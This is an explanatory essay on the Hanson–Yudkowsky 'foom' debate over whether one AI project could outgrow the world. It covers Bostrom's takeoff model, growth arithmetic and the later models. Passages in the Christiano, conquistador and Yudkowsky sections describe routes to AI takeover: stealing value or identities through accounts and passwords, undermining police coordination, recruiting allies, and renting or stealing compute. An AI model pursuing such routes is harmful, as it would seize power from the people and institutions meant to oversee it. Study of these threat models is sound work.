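# Robin Hanson's "I Still Don't Get Foom": could one AI project outgrow the rest of the world?

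## What Hanson was disputing

In July 2014 the economist Robin Hanson published a short essay, "I Still Don't Get Foom", on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on what may happen once machines think better than people do. Hanson asked how one small project could come to innovate faster than everyone else combined, when the whole world is already trying to write better software. If it cannot do that, it cannot outgrow everyone else, and it is then hard to see how it could take over the world.

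Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once shared a blog with Hanson, uses "foom" to mean a local jump in one AI's ability, over hours or weeks, to far above everything else. Others call it a hard takeoff, which the *AI takeoff* entry on the web forum LessWrong describes as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability. Most of the dispute is about the word "local". Hanson's own term is "local explosion". In such an explosion, a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine so weak that one person with the usual tools can usually beat it. Within a short time, say some weeks, the same machine can easily take over the world.

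Hanson has always found it plausible that machines will eventually do almost all mental work better than people, and he allows that smarter machines may raise economic growth rates greatly and unevenly. But he finds it implausible that growth would be so uneven that one project outgrows the rest of the world. Kaj Sotala, who summarized the earlier debate for Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), describes Hanson as expecting a decentralized intelligence explosion that could still be fast by the standards of today's economy.

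It is possible to accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still not dominate anyone, because different parties control different copies. An economist writing at Econlib (2013) doubted that superintelligence was worth much worry and was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all, but agreed with him that if it came, it would come gradually and in many places.

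Hanson also concedes that the first "em" (a working computer emulation of a particular human brain) might bring a sudden gain, because an em that almost works is not very useful. He sets that case aside and discusses only ordinary software.

### Bostrom's model of a takeoff

Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level a takeoff. He draws it as a curve of one system's ability over time that rises past several marks. The first is the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids now available in developed countries. Next is the crossover, after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from people's work on it. The civilization baseline is the level at which the system matches the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity.

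Hanson inferred that both baselines on the graph are flat because the project keeps its innovations to itself and everyone else's tools barely improve in the meantime. A flat line is a fair approximation of the ordinary economy during a very short takeoff. At Hanson's doubling time of fifteen years, world output grows by about 5 percent in a year and by less than half a percent in a month. The approximation is no longer fair if the advances that help the project also help its rivals.

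How steeply the curve rises depends on two quantities, which Bostrom puts into a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff can therefore be fast because the system becomes easier to improve or because much more effort goes into improving it. In the book's fourth chapter, *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, Bostrom gives reasons to expect both.

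Bostrom begins his discussion of recalcitrance with algorithms. Programmers might lack one key insight for a long time while they work out everything else, and the system would then leap past human level when somebody found it. Or a system might contain a general reasoner whose progress goes unnoticed because it contributes nothing until it outperforms the system's specialized routines. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's point that people see a wide gap between a village idiot and Einstein, but the two are very close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, and an AI might cross that distance in a month or so.

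Even if the algorithms are hard to improve, an AI could still become more capable by using more content and hardware. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at computer speed, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He calls such a stock of ready-made material a content overhang. A hardware overhang is a similar stock of available computing power. If the first human-level program runs on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware for it. Bostrom acknowledges that a program that already needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

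The argument from optimization power has two phases. Before the crossover most of the effort comes from people, and it grows because a promising system attracts researchers and money. After the crossover the system supplies most of the effort, so any gain in its ability adds in proportion to the effort going into the next gain. This is recursive self-improvement, an AI improving the abilities with which it makes its next improvements. Write *I* for the system's intelligence, *R* for recalcitrance and *cI* for optimization power that is proportional to intelligence. Then

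dI/dt = cI / R

and if *R* stays constant, *I* grows exponentially, with a doubling time of R ln 2 / c. Bostrom thinks this could be as short as seconds in some scenarios, though growth that requires building factories or computers would take longer.

Bostrom distinguishes takeoffs that are fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), and considers a fast or moderate one more likely than a slow one. So the range he defends is much wider than the few weeks Hanson attributes to him. A three-year takeoff would fit his conclusion but hardly count as foom.

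The equation doesn't include any other project, so Bostrom needs a further argument to get from a quick takeoff to a single winner. That argument depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A project with that advantage might use it to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. In the historical technology races he looks at, as Grace summarizes them, the runner-up was between a few months and a few years behind. A lead of that size matters little if a takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts days, the leader finishes its takeoff before the runner-up begins.

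The runner-up may be far behind even when the two takeoffs overlap. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve, ten weeks apart. If ability doubles every week, the leader is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every fifteen years, the leader is less than 1 percent more capable. This calculation assumes that the runner-up learns nothing from the leader, but Bostrom lists diffusion, the spread of innovations to other projects, among the things that would narrow the gap.

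In a guest contribution to the same reading-group post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the comments that even this would leave the team with only a modest share of total output. A 10,000-fold rise is a little over thirteen doublings, so to achieve it in four weeks the team would have to double its productivity about every two days, while the world around it takes fifteen years. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

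### From the 2008 debate to the 2014 essay

The "still" in Hanson's title refers to six years of argument. He and Yudkowsky debated the question on Overcoming Bias in 2008, in a few posts that June and then a long series from November. Hanson posed an early version of it using the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which proposes to improve its tools with its own tools, in private, until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

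At the start of the November exchange, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. In a comment he admitted to writing in a rush, Yudkowsky said that an AI feeding its output back into its own improvement would follow a curve that is flat below some threshold and "FOOM" above it.

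Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Yudkowsky argued for, and Hanson against, the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had controlled of theirs. According to Hanson's account in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. The shift does not mean much, because twenty fewer people voted the second time, and Hanson himself remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. He summarized his position by saying that no AI team was likely to find an innovation in architecture (the overall design of a system) powerful enough to take it from tiny to world-dominating within weeks.

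The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, collected the exchange in 2013 as a free book of more than 700 pages, adding a transcript of the live debate, Sotala's summary and a new technical report by Yudkowsky. After *Superintelligence* appeared the following year, Hanson read it and a few dozen reviews, and found that only two of the reviews mentioned his difficulty.

### Whether Bostrom argued for foom

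Hanson complained that Bostrom hardly touches the issue in about 300 pages, because the book is mostly about how to control a superintelligence. In a note he added on November 5, 2014, Hanson wrote that Bostrom thoughtfully analyzes the consequences of foom and names some factors that would make it more or less likely, but gives no argument that we should expect it. According to Hanson, Bostrom assumes his readers think foom is likely enough to be worth analyzing.

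Taken literally this is too strong, since Bostrom does argue for a fast or moderate takeoff. What the argument amounts to is easier to judge in the version that Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, had set out two weeks before Hanson's note. In paraphrase, its ten steps are these:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. When AI reaches human level, the recalcitrance of AI research will probably fall or hold steady.
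3. The optimization power spent on AI research will rise after that point.
4. The ratio of the two will stay similarly high for some time before the crossover.
5. Either a high ratio before the crossover produces explosive growth, or the crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI will reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster along with the AI's own ability.
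8. Recalcitrance will not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. So AI at the crossover will reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace gives page numbers in Bostrom's chapter for steps 2, 3 and 7, but not for steps 4, 5 and 8. She explains that she filled in some assumptions the chapter seems to use but does not state. She thought step 5 was the most controversial, and in her reading the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was mostly about the two halves of that step, along with the likelihood of an AI taking over the world.

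Grace's illustration suggests why the crossover may not be close. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labor. Its next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, and feedback that small takes a long time to have much effect. Google would be near the crossover only if its products did nearly everything its employees depend on. Grace also sketched a simple model of a project that starts at a tenth of the size of the world and draws on the world for its improvements. It reaches the crossover only after it has grown as large as the world, which is the outcome the crossover was supposed to explain. Bostrom can reply that the relevant quantity is the outside effort going into this one system, which is much smaller than the world's total. But his argument then depends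 heavily on how much smaller it is, and he gives no figure.

On step 2, Grace thought that developers would probably have used up the hardware and content overhangs on the way to human level. A commenter in the same discussion asked why a machine that can read very fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read. Another commenter observed that two of Bostrom's three points about algorithms explain how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, without showing that it would be low, and that the third, about a last missing insight, would apply to any technology.

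The argument therefore depends on optimization power, where Grace's view is close to Hanson's. A promising project will no doubt attract interest and money, but this happens all the time without the project coming to rival the world as a source of useful inputs to its own work. She added, in *Superintelligence 7*, that if most of a system's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast. Hanson's complaint seems to me strongest here. All ten steps concern how long AI takes to pass from one level to another, so one could accept every one of them and still expect many projects to make the passage together. Bostrom's argument from leads does address the gap between projects, but it works only if the leader's advances stay with the leader. Grace concluded only that the chapter's case for a fast takeoff was insufficient.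 Hanson goes further, because he thinks the way innovation has worked so far is evidence against a local explosion.

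## The argument from economics and the history of innovation

Hanson's case against a local explosion starts from what intelligence consists of and ends with what a small project can afford. The steps lie scattered through his 2014 Overcoming Bias essay, but six premises carry the argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, parts that each do one narrow job and work in combination.
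3. Most software innovation is detail. Much of it consists of making modules that resemble old ones but work in a somewhat different context.
4. The rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can.
5. Feedback, in which better software makes it easier to write more software, gives a project no lead if it works nearly as strongly outside the project as inside.
6. Secrecy stops others from building on a project's gains, but it also costs the project the revenue that would help it grow.

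If all six hold, a team that hopes to innovate much better than everyone else must produce much better versions of thousands of modules, with little outside income. Hanson thinks a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce nearly that much innovation.

### Intelligence as a collection of parts

The opening premise matters to the argument because it defines intelligence as average ability over many tasks, and there is no single place to improve an average. People who expect foom often point out that those who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a single underlying ability. Hanson replies that this common factor would appear even if the brain's modules varied independently. Suppose that a brain has 100 modules of independently varying quality and that each task uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tasks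 then share about 25 modules, and people's scores on them correlate at about 0.5, although there is no general ability to improve. The correlation is therefore compatible with both Hanson's view and his opponents'.

Brains and existing programs are observed to combine many modules, but it is an assumption that a future AI must gain its ability module by module, and some AI researchers reject it. In 2019 Hanson answered several of them in *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias. One was Rohin Shah, who thought deep learning had shown that a system trained on a whole task at once beats one that people have divided into parts. Hanson replied that even the best learned systems have a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope will need more.

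A better architecture might still make all the modules more useful at once. Hanson doubts this, partly because in his years in AI research, which ended around 1994, he never saw one reasonable architecture make a huge difference compared with another. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His observation about architectures is only one person's, and it concerns the systems of that time.

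Hanson also holds that hardware advances drive most software innovation, because good ideas usually exist before computers are cheap enough to run them. Anyone can buy cheaper hardware, so this kind of progress tends to reach everybody. But a project with enough money could run those ideas before prices fall and before its rivals do, so the argument is weaker against a rich project than against a poor one.

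Hanson argues that a small team specializing in the theory of intelligence could become much better at learning only by becoming much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He defends this in a follow-up on Overcoming Bias, *Irreducible Detail*, which starts from fields where good theories imply that details are hard to obtain. In thermodynamics, a system's entropy makes its exact state hard to learn. In finance, the ability to predict particular returns would be so valuable that few people can often have it. Code-breaking depends on knowing many specific things about codes, because no general method breaks them all. Hanson adds intelligence to this list and concludes that there may well be no powerful general theory of it that would give its discoverer an overwhelming lead.

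The analogy to intelligence is weaker than the examples themselves. A reader pointed out that some of the examples involve a fixed limit on prediction, while in others, such as finance, people adapt to each new theory until it stops working. Neither description clearly fits intelligence, because most tasks don't get harder when someone finds a better theory of learning, and no known law determines how hard such a theory is to find.

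Hanson had made a similar point about cities in *Is The City-ularity Near?* on Overcoming Bias. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, and nobody deeply understands why that organization works. One could imagine a mathematical theory that allowed a vastly better city, where each improvement attracted more people and raised the return on the next. Nobody worries about this, Hanson says, because cities work well by getting lots of details right. He thinks the same is true of minds. He doesn't discuss one difference, which is that programs are easier to experiment on than cities because a team can copy a program, change it and discard the result.

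### The record of innovation

Economists have some evidence on how much of innovation consists of details. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) used records of American private businesses from 1983 to 2013 to infer where growth came from. They found that most of it came from existing firms, and that improvements to existing products contributed more than new products. Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, also found that firms improving their own products accounted for most growth, but they attributed a larger role to young firms. Firms up to five years old produced almost half of growth, three times their share of employment.

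Both results fit Hanson's picture. Young firms contribute more than their size would suggest, but only by a factor of three, and that contribution is spread across thousands of firms. However, these results are averages over a whole economy, so they cannot rule out a rare project that differs greatly from the average.

In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked whether AI might be such an exception. He called progress lumpy if much of it arrives in a few large advances. A team that found a big enough lump might jump far ahead. He said that a vast literature finds most of the value of innovation in many small innovations, and he proposed using citations to test whether AI is different. Relative to the field's average, citations are distributed among papers in much the same way in most disciplines. If AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal. Hanson expected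 that they were not, but gave no figures for AI. He also noted that his opponents could object that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, however large the advance.

A commenter on that post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements went into it, and none of them added to the explosive yield by itself, but the yield then went from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson had listed nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as examples of single innovations with large value.

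Hanson accepts a similar threshold for ems, where years of detailed work could produce a sudden gain. He also thinks that an em would move intelligence from humans to machines, whereas a software explosion would have to create it. He leaves ems out of the argument for these reasons. But if detailed work can produce a sudden gain in one kind of machine intelligence, the prevalence of detail does not guarantee gradual progress in another. His argument also requires ordinary software to become more valuable piece by piece. That describes most commercial software well, but it is an assumption for a program able to take over its own research.

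Hanson argues that one project could no more invent superintelligence than one blacksmith could have invented industry. In his best-known analogy, someone in the year 1000 knows that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who invents an industry, forges it alone, and then waves it about in the city square, commanding everyone to bow. The picture is silly because industry needed thousands of inventions and sits in thousands of places, where thousands of people must operate it.

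The blacksmith example is a good argument against a lone inventor outgrowing the world, but industry did not spread evenly either. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that industrializing nations accelerated away from the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. A similar rise would take the United States from about a quarter of the world economy to a large majority of it, but a project that started with a thousandth of a percent of world output would end with less than a hundredth of a percent.

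Hanson's argument allows for growth to speed up abruptly. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he described the acceleration of human capacity as lumpy, with big transitions from primates to humans, then to farmers and then to industry.

### The growth arithmetic

Let *P* be the size of a project and *W* the size of the rest of the world, growing at constant rates *g* and *h*. After time *t*,

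P/W = (P₀/W₀) × e^((g − h)t)

where P₀ and W₀ are the starting sizes. If feedback raises both rates equally, *g* − *h* does not change and the project gains no ground. This part of Hanson's argument is simple arithmetic. Whether feedback would in fact be nearly as strong outside the project is an assumption about AI, and it depends on how much the project shares.

A hypothetical project with $1 billion in a world economy of $100 trillion would have to grow 100,000-fold to match the world economy's present size. That is about 16.6 doublings (log₂ 100,000). The table compares this project with one that starts with 1 percent of world resources.

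| Starting size | Growth needed | Doublings | Doubling time to finish in four weeks | Doubling time to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100,000-fold | 16.6 | 1.7 days | 22 days |
| $1 trillion | 100-fold | 6.6 | 4.2 days | 55 days |

Hanson puts the world economy's doubling time at fifteen years. The billion-dollar project would have to grow more than 3,000 times as fast for four weeks, and the trillion-dollar project about 1,300 times as fast. A smaller starting share therefore greatly increases the total gain a project needs, but raises the required growth rate much less. Someone who doubts that any organization can double in days will doubt both cases. But someone who thinks a 100-fold gain within a year is possible could dismiss the billion-dollar project and still worry about the trillion-dollar one.

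Forethought tried a calculation of this kind for a single company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It assumed that the company already owned $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Forethought considered this outcome plausible but unlikely. It estimated that physical capital would at first double about once a year, though it later added that AI improving its own software might shorten that time. Even in the favorable case of monthly doubling, the company starts with a thousand times as much as the billion-dollar project and has nine months to grow instead of four weeks.

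The calculation does not establish where the money comes from. Hanson's claim that secrecy reduces revenue is an observation about ordinary firms, which earn money by selling what they make. Katja Grace suggested that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to seize power, however promising it looked as a means of self-improvement. A commenter in the same reading group, diegocaleiro, compared a superintelligence to a large island with extensive internal trade that is invisible to the outside economy. Such a project could rely on its own output and would need few customers, but it would have to buy chips and electricity until it could make them itself.

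The premise that the world is already innovating as well as it can is also open to doubt, because research may be badly underfunded. Hanson responds to this doubt in a passage of his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson says that research may be underfunded, but not vastly so, and that most economic progress does not come from basic research or from a few geniuses. The passage gives fifteen such reasons in one paragraph for doubting a local explosion, which he compares to a "super-villain comic book plot". A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

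### Control without outgrowing the world

Paul Christiano's guest contribution to Grace's reading group in October 2014 reached much the same conclusion with a shorter argument. A small group with a new technology will usually do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to outweigh its small size. It will also usually sell or lease the technology, because a technology is more useful when people deploy it widely. In wartime a group has more reason to keep the technology to itself, but Christiano expected coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. Anyone who predicts a decisive advantage from AI must therefore explain why AI is unusual.

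Bostrom mainly answers that productivity could rise abruptly, and Christiano's 10,000-fold figure shows how abrupt the rise would have to be. This figure is lower than the table's 100,000-fold because it would bring a billion-dollar team only to $10 trillion, a tenth of the world economy in this illustration.

Diegocaleiro thought even this requirement was too strong. A project does not need most of the world's output to control the world if it controls the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal value instead of producing it, and if it stole faster than the world economy grows, it could eventually capture most of what others create.

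Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He argued that theft would work only if the project were better at it than the rest of the world. AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs unpunished. Hanson adds in the *Age of Em* passage that everyone outside the project, including other AIs, would work to protect themselves from theft.

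Christiano conceded that a small company could come to hold most of the world's resources if the value of different resources changed abruptly. If the capacity to do AI research went from a small part of the world economy to most of it, for instance, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. This would matter only if the change were both fast and unexpected, a combination he considered not too likely.

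Diegocaleiro replied that theft need not look like war. An AI could take over a company's identity wherever that identity exists as signatures, accounts and passwords. Or it could copy the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses while breaking up coordination among the police. These examples weaken the claim that a project must match the world's resources, since defenders who cannot coordinate cannot use all their resources. But the project would still have to acquire a large advantage over the defenders in deception or computer security.

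### Cortés and Pizarro

Small forces have taken over much larger societies at least twice in history. In the same discussion, Joshua Fox pointed out that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an American empire in the sixteenth century with a few hundred Spaniards. Another commenter, SteveG, objected that the Spaniards succeeded because they killed or captured the opposing leaders and spread diseases to which they were immune. A third commenter noted that many local rebels had joined them.

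In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo treated the help from local rebels as part of the precedent. He argued that an AI starting in a laboratory with few resources would not need godlike technology to overcome everyone else combined. The conquistadors had no such technology. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many conquistadors gave up metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. On Kokotajlo's account, conquest is a diplomatic process in which a newcomer defeats or wins over one rival at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. In the discussion after the talk, he said that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. He also cited a Portuguese commander, Afonso, who within about six years took port cities around the Indian Ocean, where Old World diseases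 gave Europeans no comparable advantage.

This seriously weakens the step from "cannot innovate faster than the world" to "cannot take over the world", because a conqueror may rely mostly on other people's resources. The growth arithmetic does not apply, for example, to someone who gains an army by persuasion.

The conquistadors, however, are a poor model of a small project that invents its own advantage. Their steel, ships and cavalry came from innovations accumulated across a large part of the Old World, which an ocean had kept from the people they conquered. An AI project's rivals would buy the same chips and read the same research, so the project would first have to open a comparable gap. Kokotajlo emphasizes skill in diplomacy and strategy, which would reduce the lead in weapons that a project needs, but the project would still have to be ahead in those skills.

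Kokotajlo acknowledged that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. When another participant asked why no empire had covered the whole world if each conquest helps with the next, Kokotajlo replied that communication and cohesion become harder as an empire grows. A third participant suggested that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who went well beyond this, split within a generation. Copies of one AI might coordinate over distance better than Spanish governors did, so this limit may not apply to them.

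## Models of self-improvement and the replies to Hanson

Yudkowsky seems never to have answered the 2014 essay directly. LessWrong's page on his debate with Hanson lists the essay among the texts that came after the 2013 debate book, and the only later piece by Yudkowsky there is a 2017 post about the Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report included in the debate book, is his fullest answer to Hanson's argument, though it came out a year before the essay. In it, he returns to the questions of the 2008 exchange.

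### Returns on reinvested thinking

The report is about what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much and how soon each round of an AI's self-improvement contributes to the next.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission releases neutrons that may cause more fissions, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

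Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. If returns are low, a self-improving AI soon stalls. If they are just high enough to sustain growth, AI speeds up the world economy without any single system mattering much, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. Foom requires returns that are both high and quick. He thinks an AI would look for quick ones, because an investment that grows by 0.1% every hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far better than one that returns 100-fold in the same time. So the AI would rewrite its own code and rent or steal computers long before it built a chip factory. By the time those gains ran out, he supposes, it might be able to design proteins, order them by mail and use them to build molecular machines.

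The hourly example assumes that the AI can find almost 9,000 such improvements in a row. If Hanson is right that progress consists mostly of details, a small project cannot do this. Yudkowsky acknowledges that improvements to code must eventually reach a limit, and he gives no estimate of *k*. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem that researchers should try to formalize.

### Chimpanzees and humans

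Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns are high comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, since natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Each step also didn't take much longer than the one before. In his account, which he admits is oversimplified, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

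He also argues from brain size. A human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If better algorithms had merely allowed the same thinking with fewer neurons, natural selection should have shrunk the brain and freed the energy for other uses. The brain grew instead, so the better algorithms must have made additional neurons more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

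Natural selection improved hominid brains from outside, with fairly steady pressure. An AI that worked on itself would apply more pressure as it became more capable. Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI will either stall, as all AIs had when he wrote, or improve faster and faster, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

This is reasonable evidence against steeply diminishing returns below the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above it. Yudkowsky warns that a step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and presumably the reverse is also true. He also concedes that humans have not recently been under strong selection for bigger brains, since Neanderthal brains may have been larger than ours.

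Hanson explains the same history differently. In the 2014 essay he says that the modules in human brains are not very different from those of other primates, but different enough to let people pass on many innovations through culture. On this account, a modest change in the brain had an enormous effect because it gave people access to everybody else's discoveries. A species can gain that access only once, and an AI that learns from human writing has it from the start.

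Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer. He accepts that one cannot credit the Moon landing to culture and then again in full to individual brains. But he doubts that people are very far past the threshold. Humans pass on skills slowly and incompletely, whereas AIs might copy a skill whole, or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He considers the objection that the step from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may matter more than the step from a little to a lot. He responds that the printing press only made an existing kind of communication cheaper, yet it preceded the Industrial Revolution. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some large thresholds, but finds it very hard to believe that none are left.

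As Yudkowsky says, growth records alone cannot settle this. If he is also right that AI has large thresholds ahead of it, then AI can gain a great deal, but it does not follow that one project would gain it alone. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that humans left chimpanzees behind partly because useful genes did not cross between the species. He added that innovations among humans spread by imitation and communication, which has limited what the first to find one can gain. He asked what barrier would stop an AI's innovations from spreading in the same way.

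Yudkowsky replied at the time that even if AIs traded improvements with one another, people could not install a better cortical algorithm in their own heads. In the 2013 report he compares people to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. His argument is a good reason to think that AIs could outgrow humans, but not that one AI project would outgrow the others.

### How feedback changes a lead

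Most organizations become only slightly more productive by using their own products. In the Google example from *Superintelligence 6*, employees spend half a percent of their working time searching, so even an instant search engine could save no more than that. An AI that does research can take over much more of the work, but the work left to people still limits the speedup. If the AI does 90 percent of a project's work instantly and people do the remaining 10 percent at their old speed, the project becomes ten times as fast.

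Grace also looked for evidence that a surge of funding speeds up progress in a technology, as Bostrom expects it will for AI. Her one test case was renewable energy, where public funding in rich countries rose steeply around the early 1980s. She found surprisingly little relationship between funding and the measures of progress, some of which followed nearly straight lines throughout. But one technology is a small sample, and money cannot buy an AI's labor until such an AI exists.

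Suppose, however, that feedback is strong. A toy case shows when it favors a single project. Let two projects start with abilities of 1 and 0.9. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's advantage stays the same in proportion: when it reaches 100, its rival is at 90. Now suppose that each project's growth depends on the square of its own ability:

dx/dt = x², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

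At t = 0.99 the leader has reached 100 and its rival about 8.3. An 11 percent lead has become a twelvefold one, although both projects follow the same rule. The leader's curve goes to infinity at t = 1, and the rival's at about t = 1.11.

The result depends on each project learning only from itself. If the two pool their advances, so that each one's proportional growth rate equals their combined ability, the leader reaches 100 much sooner, at about t = 0.52, when its rival is at 90. Sharing speeds up both projects but leaves their relative positions unchanged, which is Hanson's point about diffusion.

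The equation also puts a small project at a disadvantage. If the rest of the world starts at 1 and shares its advances, a project that starts at one hundred-thousandth of that size, like the billion-dollar project in the growth arithmetic, would take 100,000 times as long to reach infinity. To get there first, it would need to be more than 100,000 times as good at turning a given level of ability into growth. Strong feedback alone therefore does not produce a local explosion from a tiny start. The project also needs an advantage of its own, which Hanson keeps asking his opponents to describe.

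Yudkowsky argues that the size of the world is less of an advantage than it seems, because people combine their thinking inefficiently. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. About 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played much better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Chess exaggerates the inefficiency, because a team can make only one move at a time, while thousands of firms can pursue different innovations at once.

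Yudkowsky imagines conditions in which few improvements would spread between AI projects. Their designs might differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another, and leading projects might keep their research secret. Hanson thinks secrecy costs a project revenue it needs. Yudkowsky answers that nobody would sell a discovery that lets its owner take over the world in the next few seconds, because keeping it would be worth more than any price. That answer works when the payoff is that close, but a project that needs another two years must still pay for staff and electricity.

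He leans towards a local takeoff mostly because he expects returns so high that the other conditions hardly matter. If a lead of seven days is enough to finish, rivals have no time to copy anything. In a concession to Hanson, he came to take a takeoff among many AIs more seriously, both because open-source chess programs had improved faster when their developers shared algorithms and because of Hanson's reasons for expecting AI designs to become more alike.

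### Later models

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts rough numbers on the feedback, which it divides into three loops according to what the AI improves. Progress speeds up if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. The table gives Forethought's estimates of the chance that this happens in each loop alone, and of the growth in effective compute possible before physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as additional computing power.

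| What AI improves | Main delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new designs into factories and printing chips: many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

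The software loop comes closest to Yudkowsky's picture. It has the shortest delays, AI can probably automate it first, and it needs few outside partners. Forethought thinks it could concentrate power in one country or even one company. Chip technology would involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and chip production would spread power across mining, construction and energy as well. Although the software loop most favors a single winner, it is also the least likely of the three to accelerate. Forethought's central estimate is that doubling cognitive effort on software yields 1.2 doublings of output, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence does not show whether AI is above the threshold for acceleration.

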